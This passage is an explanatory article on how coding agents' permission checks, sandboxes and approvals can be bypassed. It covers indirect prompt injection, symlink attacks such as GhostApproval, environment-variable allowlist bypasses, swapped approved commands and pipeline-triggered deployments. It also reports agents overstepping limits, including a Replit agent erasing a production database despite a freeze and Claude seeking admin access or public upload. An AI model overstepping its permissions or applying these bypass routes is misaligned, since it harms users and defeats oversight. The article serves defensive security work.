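# When permitted actions compose into forbidden effects in agent permission systems

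## What an agent's permission check looks at

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes agents as hybrids of conventional software and AI models. The model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are functions the conventional software provides for fetching information, writing files, sending email or running programs. Because a wrong action can destroy data or reveal a secret, that software usually includes a permission system that decides which actions to allow.

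Most permission systems identify an action by the name of the tool, the text of a command, the path of a file or the address of a website. Any damage comes from the action's effects, which can depend on what the agent did earlier or on other programs that respond to the action. An agent can therefore take several permitted actions that together produce a result the permissions are meant to prevent.

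### The path of one request

Agents work in a cycle called the agent loop. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for holding back a command's effects until a policy check, describes the loop as follows. The software sends the conversation so far to the model, which may reply with a tool call, a short request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. A run is one complete sequence of actions on one task.

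The permission check happens after the agent requests an action but before the action runs, so it has only the text of the request to examine. For some tools, that text is informative enough. The shell, which lets people operate a computer by typing commands, is harder to check because a single command can start other programs that open many files and contact many hosts. Coding agents rely heavily on the shell. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub's Copilot CLI all run shell commands on the user's own computer.

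Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test, and the model requests a command that runs the test suite. Claude Code first compares the request with a list of rules. As Anthropic documents them, a deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule makes it wait for confirmation, and an allow rule lets it through without a question. Claude Code looks for a match among the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match settles the matter. A broad deny rule therefore beats a narrower allow rule. What a rule reads depends on the tool:

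| Request | What Claude Code's rule reads | What the rule does not reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a shell command | The command text, with compound commands split into parts | The same program started in another form |
| Read or edit a file | The path, and the file to which it leads | A script that opens the file itself |
| Fetch a web page | The hostname | A shell program that contacts the same host |
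| Use a connected service | The names of the server and the tool | The tool's behaviour behind that name |

Claude Code's rule matching is more careful than a plain text search. Every part of a compound command needs permission, and Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot parse a command. Even so, Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

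A sandbox provides a firmer boundary by having the operating system limit the files and network hosts that a program can reach. The limits apply to the command and every process it starts, regardless of the command's text. In Anthropic's default configuration, sandboxed commands can write to the project directory and a temporary directory, and a first connection to a new host needs approval. Users have to turn the sandbox on, and it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools and local connectors to other services run outside it.

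The last stage is the approval request, which holds the action until it is accepted by the user or by a permission checker, a language model that decides in the user's place. The stages also affect one another. With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run most shell commands without asking, because the sandbox already limits them. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to retry it outside the sandbox, and normally a person or a permission checker has to agree. But an existing allow rule that matches the command approves the retry automatically. A rule the user wrote to reduce interruptions therefore also lets the command run outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled such retries with a setting Anthropic provides.

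According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and with writing limited to the active workspace. Within those limits, Codex edits files and runs commands without asking. It requests approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. For exceptions, OpenAI offers rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands outside the sandbox, based on how the command text begins. Tools from connected apps need approval whenever the tool's own description marks it as destructive, so this check relies on what the tool's maker declared.

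### Labels and effects

An *action label* is the tool name, command text, file path, host or request type that a permission check uses to identify an action. An *effect* is a change in the world, or a disclosure of information, that the action causes directly or through other programs. Label-based control allows or refuses an action based on its label, while effect-based control uses the effects the action has or would have.

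An action's name doesn't determine its effect, and actions with different names can have the same effect. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture, gives an example in which a rule against reading a private key blocks the agent's file-reading tool but not a shell command that prints the file. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now also applies such rules to the common file-reading commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself.

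A push sends a developer's committed code to a shared repository. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. Only the team can read code in a private repository, while anyone can read it in a public one. The command text may not reveal which kind of repository it is, and a rule that allows pushes allows both the routine push and the leak.

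A sandbox handles the first case well and the second poorly. When it is on, Claude Code has the operating system enforce its file rules, so the script can't open the key either. But the sandbox also checks only paths and hosts, so if the private and public repositories are on the same hosting service, a sandbox that allows the service allows pushes to both. Kim and colleagues make the general point in the *FLOWSH* paper that a task's safety depends on when and how the agent uses a resource, which a fixed list of permitted resources cannot express.

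Another lecture in the same course, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, bases its rules on effects, sorting them into tiers by severity and reversibility. Reading a repository or editing a working copy can proceed automatically. Sending an email or deploying software needs a person's approval of that exact effect, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. The tier doesn't depend on which tool or command produced the effect. Someone still has to establish, before or during the action, which tier the effect belongs to.

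That difficulty is the main reason labels remain in use. Matching text against a rule takes almost no computation, whereas a model-based permission checker needs extra computation for each call it reviews. The same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. An administrator can read the list, keep it under version control and impose it on a whole organisation; in Claude Code, no user or project setting can override an administrator's rule. The label is also complete before the action runs, when blocking the action still prevents the harm. The effects of a shell command, by contrast, depend on the state of the machine and the programs it starts, and Kim and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably predict them from the command.

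Rules are readable only when they are narrow, and many users write broad ones. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed every shell command outright, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which it regards as practically the same. An administrator can learn almost nothing about effects from a rule that broad.

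### Composition, with and without an attacker

Actions compose when several of them, or one action and another program's reaction to it, combine to produce a single effect. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential design document and to fetch public web pages, both ordinary permissions. If the agent puts part of the document into the URL of a page it requests, whoever runs the site receives that part. A check that examines only the web request finds an ordinary request to a permitted host.

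This can happen through prompt injection, in which text the agent reads gets it to follow someone else's instructions. Prompt injection works because the model receives its user's instructions and the contents of files and web pages as parts of one conversation, and can mistake those contents for instructions from the user. In their survey, Kim and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the text reaches the agent inside the user's own input, from indirect injection, where an attacker plants it in a page or document that the agent later retrieves. An attacker using the indirect form needs no access to the user's computer and uses whatever permissions the agent already has.

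Models differ in how often indirect injection succeeds against them. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect-injection scenarios, ten times each, against versions of Claude Code and Codex current in July 2026. With approval requests switched off, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against the newest Claude models tested and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a common browser integration instead of each company's own, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products. Both companies have since released newer models.

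An agent can also reach a forbidden effect without an attacker, by mistake or by persisting with its task. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A permission checker stopped both actions. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation. According to UT Austin's account of the case, a single credential gave access to both the production database and the development database, where the same command would have been ordinary work.

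Defences that look only for malicious text will miss cases like these, which are unlikely to disappear as models improve. Anthropic observes in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

### How closely people review requests

If labels reveal too little, a person could supply the missing judgement, but people approve nearly every request. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and in August it reported 97%. A high rate does not prove inattention because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests concern harmless commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits, compared with 3% of single actions. These two rates are only loosely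 comparable, because people reject a plan when they want a different one, not because they judge it dangerous.

Firmer evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it only as a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the prepared environment, so developers guarding their own projects may well refuse more often. Anthropic also had a product decision to support, since it published the result while making its permission checker the default on several subscription plans. The decline over a session is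 harder to attribute to either factor, and it fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each further request.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspect ones. About half of the respondents used agents daily. The survey listed seven types of action and asked how often people approved each without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet, external services or connected tools.

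Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, but the sample is too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who were not (43%). However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code reviewed several sensitive types of action more closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check.

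The survey relied on people's reports of their own habits, which they may have misremembered or flattered, and the sample was not random. It also did not ask about allow rules, so it cannot show how many actions ran without a permission request. The survey establishes that approving requests at a glance is common, but it does not measure how much harm results, and a quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar and low-risk.

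One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Another is to ask users about an action's effects. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that people decide by an action's scope and risk and by whether it fits the task. Claude Code's request to run a shell command shows a short description and the command text, so the user has to infer any effects these don't state.

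Letting users write rules about consequences does not automatically solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The consequence rules participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model do the review. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

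## How an allowed file write can start a deployment

A person who reads every approval request closely can still miss an effect that another program produces later. Software teams run many programs that react to changed files, and engineers call the event that starts such a reaction a *trigger*. One of the most powerful of these programs is the build pipeline, also called CI/CD, which automatically tests, builds and deploys code when a repository changes. Deploying a program puts a new version into use, for instance on a company's public website.

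The code-hosting service GitHub runs pipelines through GitHub Actions. A team writes a *workflow*, a text file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder that lists the triggers and the steps to run. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, triggers can include pushing code, opening an issue, or adding a label to an issue. A workflow that deploys also needs a credential for the live server, which teams store with GitHub as a *secret* so that individual developers and their agents don't need to hold it.

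### A bug fix that reaches customers

Suppose a company keeps its online shop's code in a GitHub repository. A workflow deploys the shop after every push to the main branch, the default version of the code. A developer asks Claude Code to correct how the shop rounds prices and to push the fix. The developer expects a colleague to test the fix before customers see it, and has forgotten about the workflow. Claude Code is in auto mode, which sends most approval requests to the permission checker. Claude Code has no credential for the live server.

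| Step | Who acts | What Claude Code's permission check sees | Authority used | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the pricing code | The agent | A path inside the project | The developer's account on the computer | One file on that computer |
| Push the fix | The agent | A push to the project's usual repository | The developer's write access on GitHub | The team's shared code |
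| Start the workflow | GitHub | Nothing | The team's workflow file | A pipeline run begins on another machine |
| Test, build and deploy | The pipeline | Nothing | The live server's credential | Customers see the new prices |

Every step is permitted. According to Anthropic's documentation for auto mode, Claude Code accepts ordinary edits in the working directory without consulting the checker, and the checker by default allows a push to any branch of the current repository, including the default one. GitHub starts the workflow because the push came from an account with write access, and all such accounts can trigger workflows by default. The pipeline deploys because the team configured it to.

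The checker also has a default rule against production deployments, which would apply if the agent contacted the live server, but the agent never requests a deployment. The only request the checker could refuse is the push, and it may lack the information to predict what the push will do. When Claude Code calls the checker directly, instead of leaving the review to Anthropic's servers, it sends the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions other than simple reads and searches. It leaves out the results of those actions so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the checker directly. As a result, the checker doesn't receive the contents of the workflow file, even if the agent has just read it.

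Unless the user or the project's instructions mention the automatic deployment, the checker has little evidence of it except the branch's name. Anthropic's rules use the name to withhold the usual permission from a push to a non-default branch called `production`, which the checker judges separately. A push to the default branch doesn't get this separate judgment, even if the team deploys from that branch, although the checker still examines what the push contains.

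According to Anthropic, the checker blocked every direct push to the default branch until version 2.1.203. That rule would have stopped the shop's deployment, but also many pushes that deploy nothing. Users can still add an ask rule for pushes, but the approval request shows only the push, so the person approving it has to remember what it will trigger.

In one sense the agent had permission to deploy, because the team had decided that anyone who pushes to the main branch may release the shop. But the team recorded that decision in the workflow file and GitHub's access settings, and Claude Code doesn't take its permissions from either. An administrator who read only the agent's rules would conclude that it could not deploy.

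### Changing the pipeline and changing what it ships

The price fix doesn't change the workflow file, but an agent could edit that file too, since it sits in the repository with the rest of the code. GitHub explained in June 2026 that a workflow ran from the version of the file in the commit that triggered it, so a single push could replace the pipeline's instructions and run the new ones. Those instructions could use the pipeline's credentials for something the team never planned. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that secrets applied to a whole repository or organisation, and that the machines it provides to run workflows could contact any host. It planned to let teams tie each secret to particular branches or workflows, so that a modified workflow would not receive it.

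Tying secrets to approved workflows would not stop the price fix from being deployed, because the approved workflow would still run on the approved branch, carry out the same steps and ship the changed code. A rule against editing workflow files would not stop it either. To prevent the deployment with path rules, a team would have to forbid edits to every file that the pipeline ships, and the agent could no longer fix the bug. Ordinary code can also run inside the pipeline before anything ships, because workflows commonly run the project's tests and build scripts. An agent asked to repair a failing test may have to edit those files.

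Whether a change to a file will deploy anything depends on the workflow's filters, not only on the file's path. In one of GitHub's examples, the workflow ignores a push that changes only the documentation folder but runs if the push changes any file outside it. The filters have exceptions. The workflow always runs if a push has more than 1,000 commits or if GitHub runs out of time while working out what changed. If more than 3,000 files differ and no matching file is among the first 3,000, the workflow does not run. A program that predicts when a workflow will run would have to reproduce these rules.

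### Files that act later

The same pattern occurs on a developer's own computer, where several kinds of file do nothing until another program uses them.

| File | Program that uses it | Typical trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version-control hook, a script attached to an operation such as a commit | Git, which records versions of the code | The developer commits a change |
| Editor task file | The code editor | The developer opens the project or starts a task |
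| Shell startup file | The shell | The developer opens a terminal |
| Package-manager settings | The program that installs software libraries | The developer installs a library |
| Agent settings | The agent's own software | The developer starts a session |

In each case the agent only writes text. A program that the developer starts later executes the text or uses it as configuration, usually with the developer's full authority. A sandbox around the agent's commands does not cover that program. For example, if the developer commits code from a separate terminal the next morning, Git runs the hook outside the sandbox. The agent's run may have ended by then, and its record shows a file edit. FLOWSH, by Kim and colleagues, prevents other programs from acting on a command's file changes before the policy check.

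A sandbox that confines writing to the project blocks changes to shell startup files, which usually sit in the developer's home folder. Hooks and editor tasks usually sit inside the project, where the agent needs to write, so the same sandbox leaves them open to change.

An agent's own settings are a special case because a write to them can change the permission system itself. Before OpenAI let repositories carry settings for Codex, its developers made the project's `.codex` folder read-only inside the sandbox, as they had already done for Git's folder. Without this protection, a command with ordinary permission to write in the project could have changed the settings for Codex's next run. The developers' test runs real sandboxed commands and confirms that they cannot write to Codex's settings file or to a hook that Git runs before a commit. At first the protection worked only on macOS.

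Claude Code also ignores a project settings file that selects auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks, so neither an agent's edit nor a settings file in a downloaded repository can turn these modes on. A project's settings can still select other modes, including one that accepts file edits without the user's approval.

### Protected paths and workflow permissions

Both companies keep lists of *protected paths*, files and folders that get stricter treatment than the rest of the project. Claude Code's list covers Git's folder, editor folders, shell startup files, package-manager settings and most of Claude Code's own configuration. An allow rule in the user's settings cannot approve a write to these paths in advance. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, the user decides whether to allow the write in Manual mode, and the permission checker decides in auto mode.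 Claude Code refuses the write in a mode meant for unattended work and allows it in the mode that skips permission checks.

The default list OpenAI documented for Codex in May 2026 is shorter. It makes Git's folder, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only to sandboxed commands. Users can extend the list, and an example in OpenAI's *Permissions* also makes development container settings read-only.

Neither default list includes `.github/workflows`, and neither could include ordinary source code without making the agent useless for programming. Such lists also need constant additions. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic added folders that Claude Code loads plug-ins from and files that a settings file links to. Codex's default block on network access matters more for the shop because it makes a push wait for approval, though the approval request might not mention a deployment.

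Anthropic's Claude Code lets the agent edit workflow files like other project files, and the checker examines the change later, when the agent commits or pushes it. By default, the checker blocks a change that would send secrets somewhere new when it runs or widen what a deployment publishes. This rule covers scripts as well as workflow files, on every branch, whether or not the push triggers the pipeline. To allow such a change, the user has to approve what it will do when it runs, not just the push. This is effect-based control, but it depends on a model interpreting the change correctly. It would not stop the price fix, which moves no secrets and publishes nothing extra.

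GitHub has its own restriction on workflow files. An outside service can connect to GitHub as a *GitHub App*, with its own identity and list of permissions. As GitHub explains, an app needs the "Contents" permission to read and write code through Git, and a separate "Workflows" permission, added in 2020, for files in the workflows folder. An agent that connects as an app with the Contents permission but not the Workflows permission cannot rewrite the pipeline, but it can still push source code for the pipeline to deploy. The restriction doesn't apply in the shop example, because Claude Code pushes with the developer's credentials.

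GitHub gives workflows a built-in token for working on their own repository, and a push made with that token does not start another workflow. GitHub introduced this rule to prevent endless loops, but it also limits what an agent running inside the pipeline can trigger. There are two exceptions: explicit requests to start a workflow always work, and when a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposal to merge changes), the resulting runs wait for approval from someone with write access. The rule does not apply to personal tokens or app tokens, so teams can use those if they want automation to trigger workflows freely.

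### Approval before the pipeline runs

GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as pull requests. By default, no workflow runs on those changes until a person approves it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot's position to that of an outside contributor to an open-source project. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement, because waiting delays the test results that show whether Copilot's work succeeded. GitHub warns that unreviewed code from Copilot may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

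GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflows folder. That advice helps them catch a rewritten pipeline, which stands out in a list of changed files, but they have to understand the pricing code to find an error in it. If a repository requires approvals before a merge, the approval of the user who worked with Copilot doesn't count, so someone else has to review the change. Once someone merged the change into the main branch, the shop's usual workflow would deploy it.

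These safeguards depend on GitHub attributing the change to an agent. When Claude Code or Codex pushes with a developer's credentials, GitHub attributes the push to the developer. A team can instead give the agent its own account and use the workflow execution protections that GitHub introduced in June 2026. An administrator lists which users, roles and apps may trigger workflows and which events may do so, and GitHub checks these rules before a workflow runs. The agent's account can then be allowed to contribute code but not to start the pipeline. A trial setting shows what the rules would block before they take effect.

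With such a rule, the agent's push would no longer deploy the shop. But the price fix would still be on the main branch, and the next push by an authorised colleague would deploy it. The rule controls who starts the pipeline, but a run usually ships everything on the branch, whoever wrote it.

In July 2026, after attackers had used stolen credentials to push malicious workflows, GitHub began holding workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. A collaborator with write access has to approve them while signed in through a web browser. The hold applies only to public repositories on GitHub's main site. It is also poorly suited to catching agent mistakes, such as an incorrect price fix, because they aren't malicious.

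### Reviewers for the deployment itself

Required reviewers come closer to controlling the effect. A team can define an *environment*, a named deployment target such as the live shop, with its own secrets and protection rules. According to GitHub, a job that refers to the environment must satisfy those rules before it runs or reads the secrets. Jobs that do not refer to the environment cannot read its secrets. The rules can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, and only one of them has to approve.

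If the company moved the live server's credential into such an environment, the pipeline could still test the price fix, but a reviewer would have to approve the deployment. A rewritten workflow would need the same approval, because a job that didn't reference the environment couldn't get the credential. The protection applies whichever file or push starts the deployment, since deploying always requires the credential. The team must also keep copies of the credential out of the repository's ordinary secrets, where a job could use them without review.

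GitHub also lets reviewers approve their own deployments unless the team turns on an option, added in October 2023, that prevents it. If Claude Code pushes under a developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the person who started the deployment. A developer who is also a listed reviewer could therefore approve the agent's release alone. Requiring a second person helps only if that person examines what is about to ship, and approval fatigue can affect them too.

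The software registry npm offers a similar safeguard for publishing packages. According to GitHub, maintainers have been able since May 2026 to hold each new release until someone approves it with a second proof of identity. This safeguard is optional, like the ban on approving one's own deployments. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only for public repositories, so a company that keeps its shop's code private would need the Enterprise plan.

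## When an approval no longer matches what runs

A person who approves an action approves a description of it, such as a file name, the text of a command or the version of a program waiting to go live. The software acts on the approval later, sometimes within a second and sometimes after days. If the description left something out, or if something changes before the software acts, the effect can differ from what the person intended. Reading the request carefully doesn't prevent this, because the request can look the same whether or not the effect will differ.

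An approval can fail to match what runs in three main ways. A file name can lead to a different file from the one approved. An earlier permitted step can change the conditions under which an approved command runs. The approved content, or the authority for the approval, can also change after the person has agreed.

### A file name that leads elsewhere

A symbolic link is a file that redirects any program that opens it to another path. In *GhostApproval* (July 2026), the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants followed such links out of the project they were working on. In the attack, a developer downloads a repository that an attacker has prepared and asks the agent to set it up. The repository's instructions tell the agent to edit what looks like a project settings file but is actually a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, such as the one that controls who may log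 in. The permission covers an edit inside the project, but the edit can give the attacker lasting remote access to the developer's machine.

| Assistant | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | A request that named the link, not its target | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named the link, not its target | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
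| Claude Code | A request that named the link, not its target | Rejected the report; current versions show a warning |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |
| Augment | No request at all | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |

Only the first three assistants got an approval that didn't match the write. Amazon Q and Windsurf had already changed the file by the time the developer could respond, and Augment never asked for approval. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the Amazon Q flaw to missing validation of links that lead outside the workspace, and credits Wiz with reporting it. Google, AWS and Cursor each took about three months to release a fix.

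Wiz recommends that an assistant find the link's real target before asking for approval, warn the developer if the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the developer answers.

### Whether the user had consented

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the fact that the file was a link to Claude Code's own settings, but the approval request showed only an edit to the project file. Wiz reported the case on 14 February 2026. Anthropic disagreed that it was a vulnerability and closed the report the next day as outside its threat model, the set of dangers it undertakes to guard against. Users have to confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it, and here the user had also accepted the edit.

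Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. The user approved a change to one file and the agent changed another, so in Wiz's view the consent was only formal. Wiz says it has no definitive answer on whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects, but it points out that Google, AWS and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions.

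On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to add a warning about links in Claude Code 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It also said its earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. Wiz published this statement, but its table of affected versions lists 2.1.42, a later release. Both accounts could be true if the warning did not appear in the case Wiz tested. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards find the link's target and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file.

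Anthropic does treat some link problems as security flaws. GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) records that, before version 2.1.7, Claude Code could read a file through a link even if the user had written a rule denying access to it. In March 2026 Anthropic also fixed a flaw that let Claude Code write outside the working directory through a linked folder when it was in the mode that accepts edits without asking. In neither case had a person accepted the particular action, whereas Anthropic's response to GhostApproval relied on the user having done so.

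Wiz has the stronger argument on whether the user agreed to this write, because trusting a folder means trusting its contents, and this link led outside the folder. The warning that Anthropic added gives the user the information that was missing. Anthropic's position still has some merit, since a developer who trusts a hostile repository and runs its tests has let the attacker's code run anyway.

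### An earlier step that changes a later command

A developer can also read and approve the exact text of a command and still get an unexpected effect. Programs take some settings from *environment variables*, named values that the shell passes to the programs it starts. If a variable changes, the same command text can do something different.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an Auto-Run mode that runs commands on an allowlist without asking for approval. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the public record for the flaw CVE-2026-22708, some commands built into the shell also ran without approval, even though they were not on the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these commands and change environment variables that trusted commands depend on.

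In *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026), Lisichkin showed that this let an attacker's code run with the developer's authority when the developer approved a routine command. If the routine command was on the allowlist, no approval was needed. The silent preparation worked even when the allowlist was empty, and Lisichkin found variants that needed no later command.

Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, reported the flaw in August 2025. The next month Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and said it had two major initiatives under way. In January 2026 Cursor released a fix that asks for approval of any command its parser cannot classify. The company also issued guidelines that discourage allowlists, and it describes its own allowlist as best-effort and not a security guarantee. The public record gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

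Cursor's fix has a person review the preparatory step, and that person has to foresee how a changed setting will affect later commands. Lisichkin doubts that any check of command text can be enough. An allowlist approves the commands an attacker would choose, so Lisichkin would abandon allowlists and let agents run commands freely inside an isolated environment. Isolation limits what an altered command can affect, but within those limits the command can still do something its text doesn't suggest.

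Asking again just before the command runs would not have helped either, because the variable had already changed when the developer approved the command. The link in GhostApproval also already led elsewhere at the time of approval. Nothing changes between approval and execution in these cases, so the approval has to cover more facts.

### Changes after approval

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem occurs when a program checks a condition and then acts on it after another program, or the agent itself, has changed it. The problem is much older than AI agents, but an agent often spends several steps preparing an action between reading the approval and carrying it out, which leaves more time for something to change.

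Cursor had such a gap in its handling of connected services. A project's settings file can list each service's name and the command that starts it, and Cursor asked the developer to approve each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu found in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) that Cursor tied that approval only to the entry's name. Anyone able to edit the shared repository could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless entry and then replace its command. The new command would run on the colleague's computer each time the project opened. Cursor confirmed in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that the swap triggered no warning or new approval request.

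Charikov and colleagues at Check Point Research reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix 13 days later. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The rule is simple to enforce, but it interrupts developers over trivial changes, which adds to approval fatigue.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, used to tie approvals to the text of a command but not to the script the command ran. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that a caller could get approval to run a script, rewrite it and run the new contents under the old approval. The fix takes a snapshot of the script at approval and blocks the run if the script has changed. The first version, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few other languages. The next day the maintainers found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, and they completed the fix on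 9 March. To take a snapshot, OpenClaw has to identify which part of a command names the script file, and that differs between programs.

Permission for an action can change while the action itself stays the same. OpenClaw can queue actions for another machine. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail*, it did not check queued actions against the current policy on delivery, so an action could run even if the owner had tightened the policy after it was queued. OpenClaw has checked the policy at delivery since version 2026.3.22. The security firm VulnCheck rated the flaw's severity low, at 2.3 out of 10.

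### Seventeen repaired approvals

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 published advisories of this kind, all with fixes: 13 for OpenClaw and two each for Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Claude Code could load a plug-in from a branch with the same name as the exact version the user had approved, and an OpenClaw approval could leave out some of the inputs the command then used. Both products now check the information they had missed.

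In the other five cases, the approval still applied after something changed. Three of these changes were the replaced service command in Cursor, the rewritten script in OpenClaw, and the tightened policy in OpenClaw. In the fourth case, a command name came to refer to a different program. The fifth combines a misleading name with a later change. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) describes how someone could redirect a linked working folder between approval and execution. OpenClaw now refuses to use a link as the working folder.

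The review does not estimate how common such failures are. Most of the advisories concern a single product, and Santos-Grueiro excluded four borderline cases, forged approvals, actions run without approval, and errors in parsing commands. Parsing errors continue to appear. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026, two of them for agents whose approval check interpreted a command differently than the shell did. Mistral had fixed one of these agents, Vibe, in September. The developers of the other, Roo Code, had closed the project in May, so its users will get no fix.

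Santos-Grueiro observes that each of the 17 fixes checks one fact, usually at the moment of execution, and proposes instead a general rule for which facts must be true together.

### Commit-time authorization

Under *commit-time authorization*, a service may apply an effect only if at least one complete and current justification authorises exactly that effect at the commit, the moment the effect becomes durable. An effect becomes durable when it changes something that matters outside the agent, such as an account, a sent message or a deployed program. Santos-Grueiro calls the component that commits the effect the *sink*. The exact effect consists of an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a short fingerprint computed from the full contents of the request.

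A justification can have five parts. The examples in the table apply them to the online shop whose pipeline releases a price fix.

| Part | What it has to establish | Example for the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Someone with authority approved this effect and has not withdrawn the approval | The release manager's approval |
| Premises | The facts on which the approval relied still hold | The live shop still runs the version the manager saw |
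| Dependencies | Any required earlier steps have finished | The tests have passed |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The same package, going to the same server |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Every policy has to require a grant and a binding, and the service's owner decides which of the other parts apply. In symbols, if *x* is the current state together with the requested effect, and *C* is the set of justifications on offer, the service may proceed only if

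∃ *J* ∈ *C* such that Valid(*x*, *J*).

A justification *J* is valid if it contains every required part, each part comes from a source trusted to supply it, all the parts belong to *J*, and all of them hold now. A single justification must pass all four tests. If one approval lapses while another still covers the same effect, the service can proceed using the second.

Requiring all parts to belong together prevents an error that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. Suppose a manager approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives a second approval for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each part separately finds that the first approval is still in force and that the version number in the second is still current. Both findings are true, but no approval in force covers a change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro found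 this error only in test cases built to contain it, not in the 17 advisories.

In the shop, the binding would also stop a colleague's later push from releasing the agent's price fix under the old approval, a case that GitHub's rules on who may start a pipeline do not cover. The package built after that push would differ from the one the manager approved, so the approval would not apply to it.

### How COMMITGATE applies the rule

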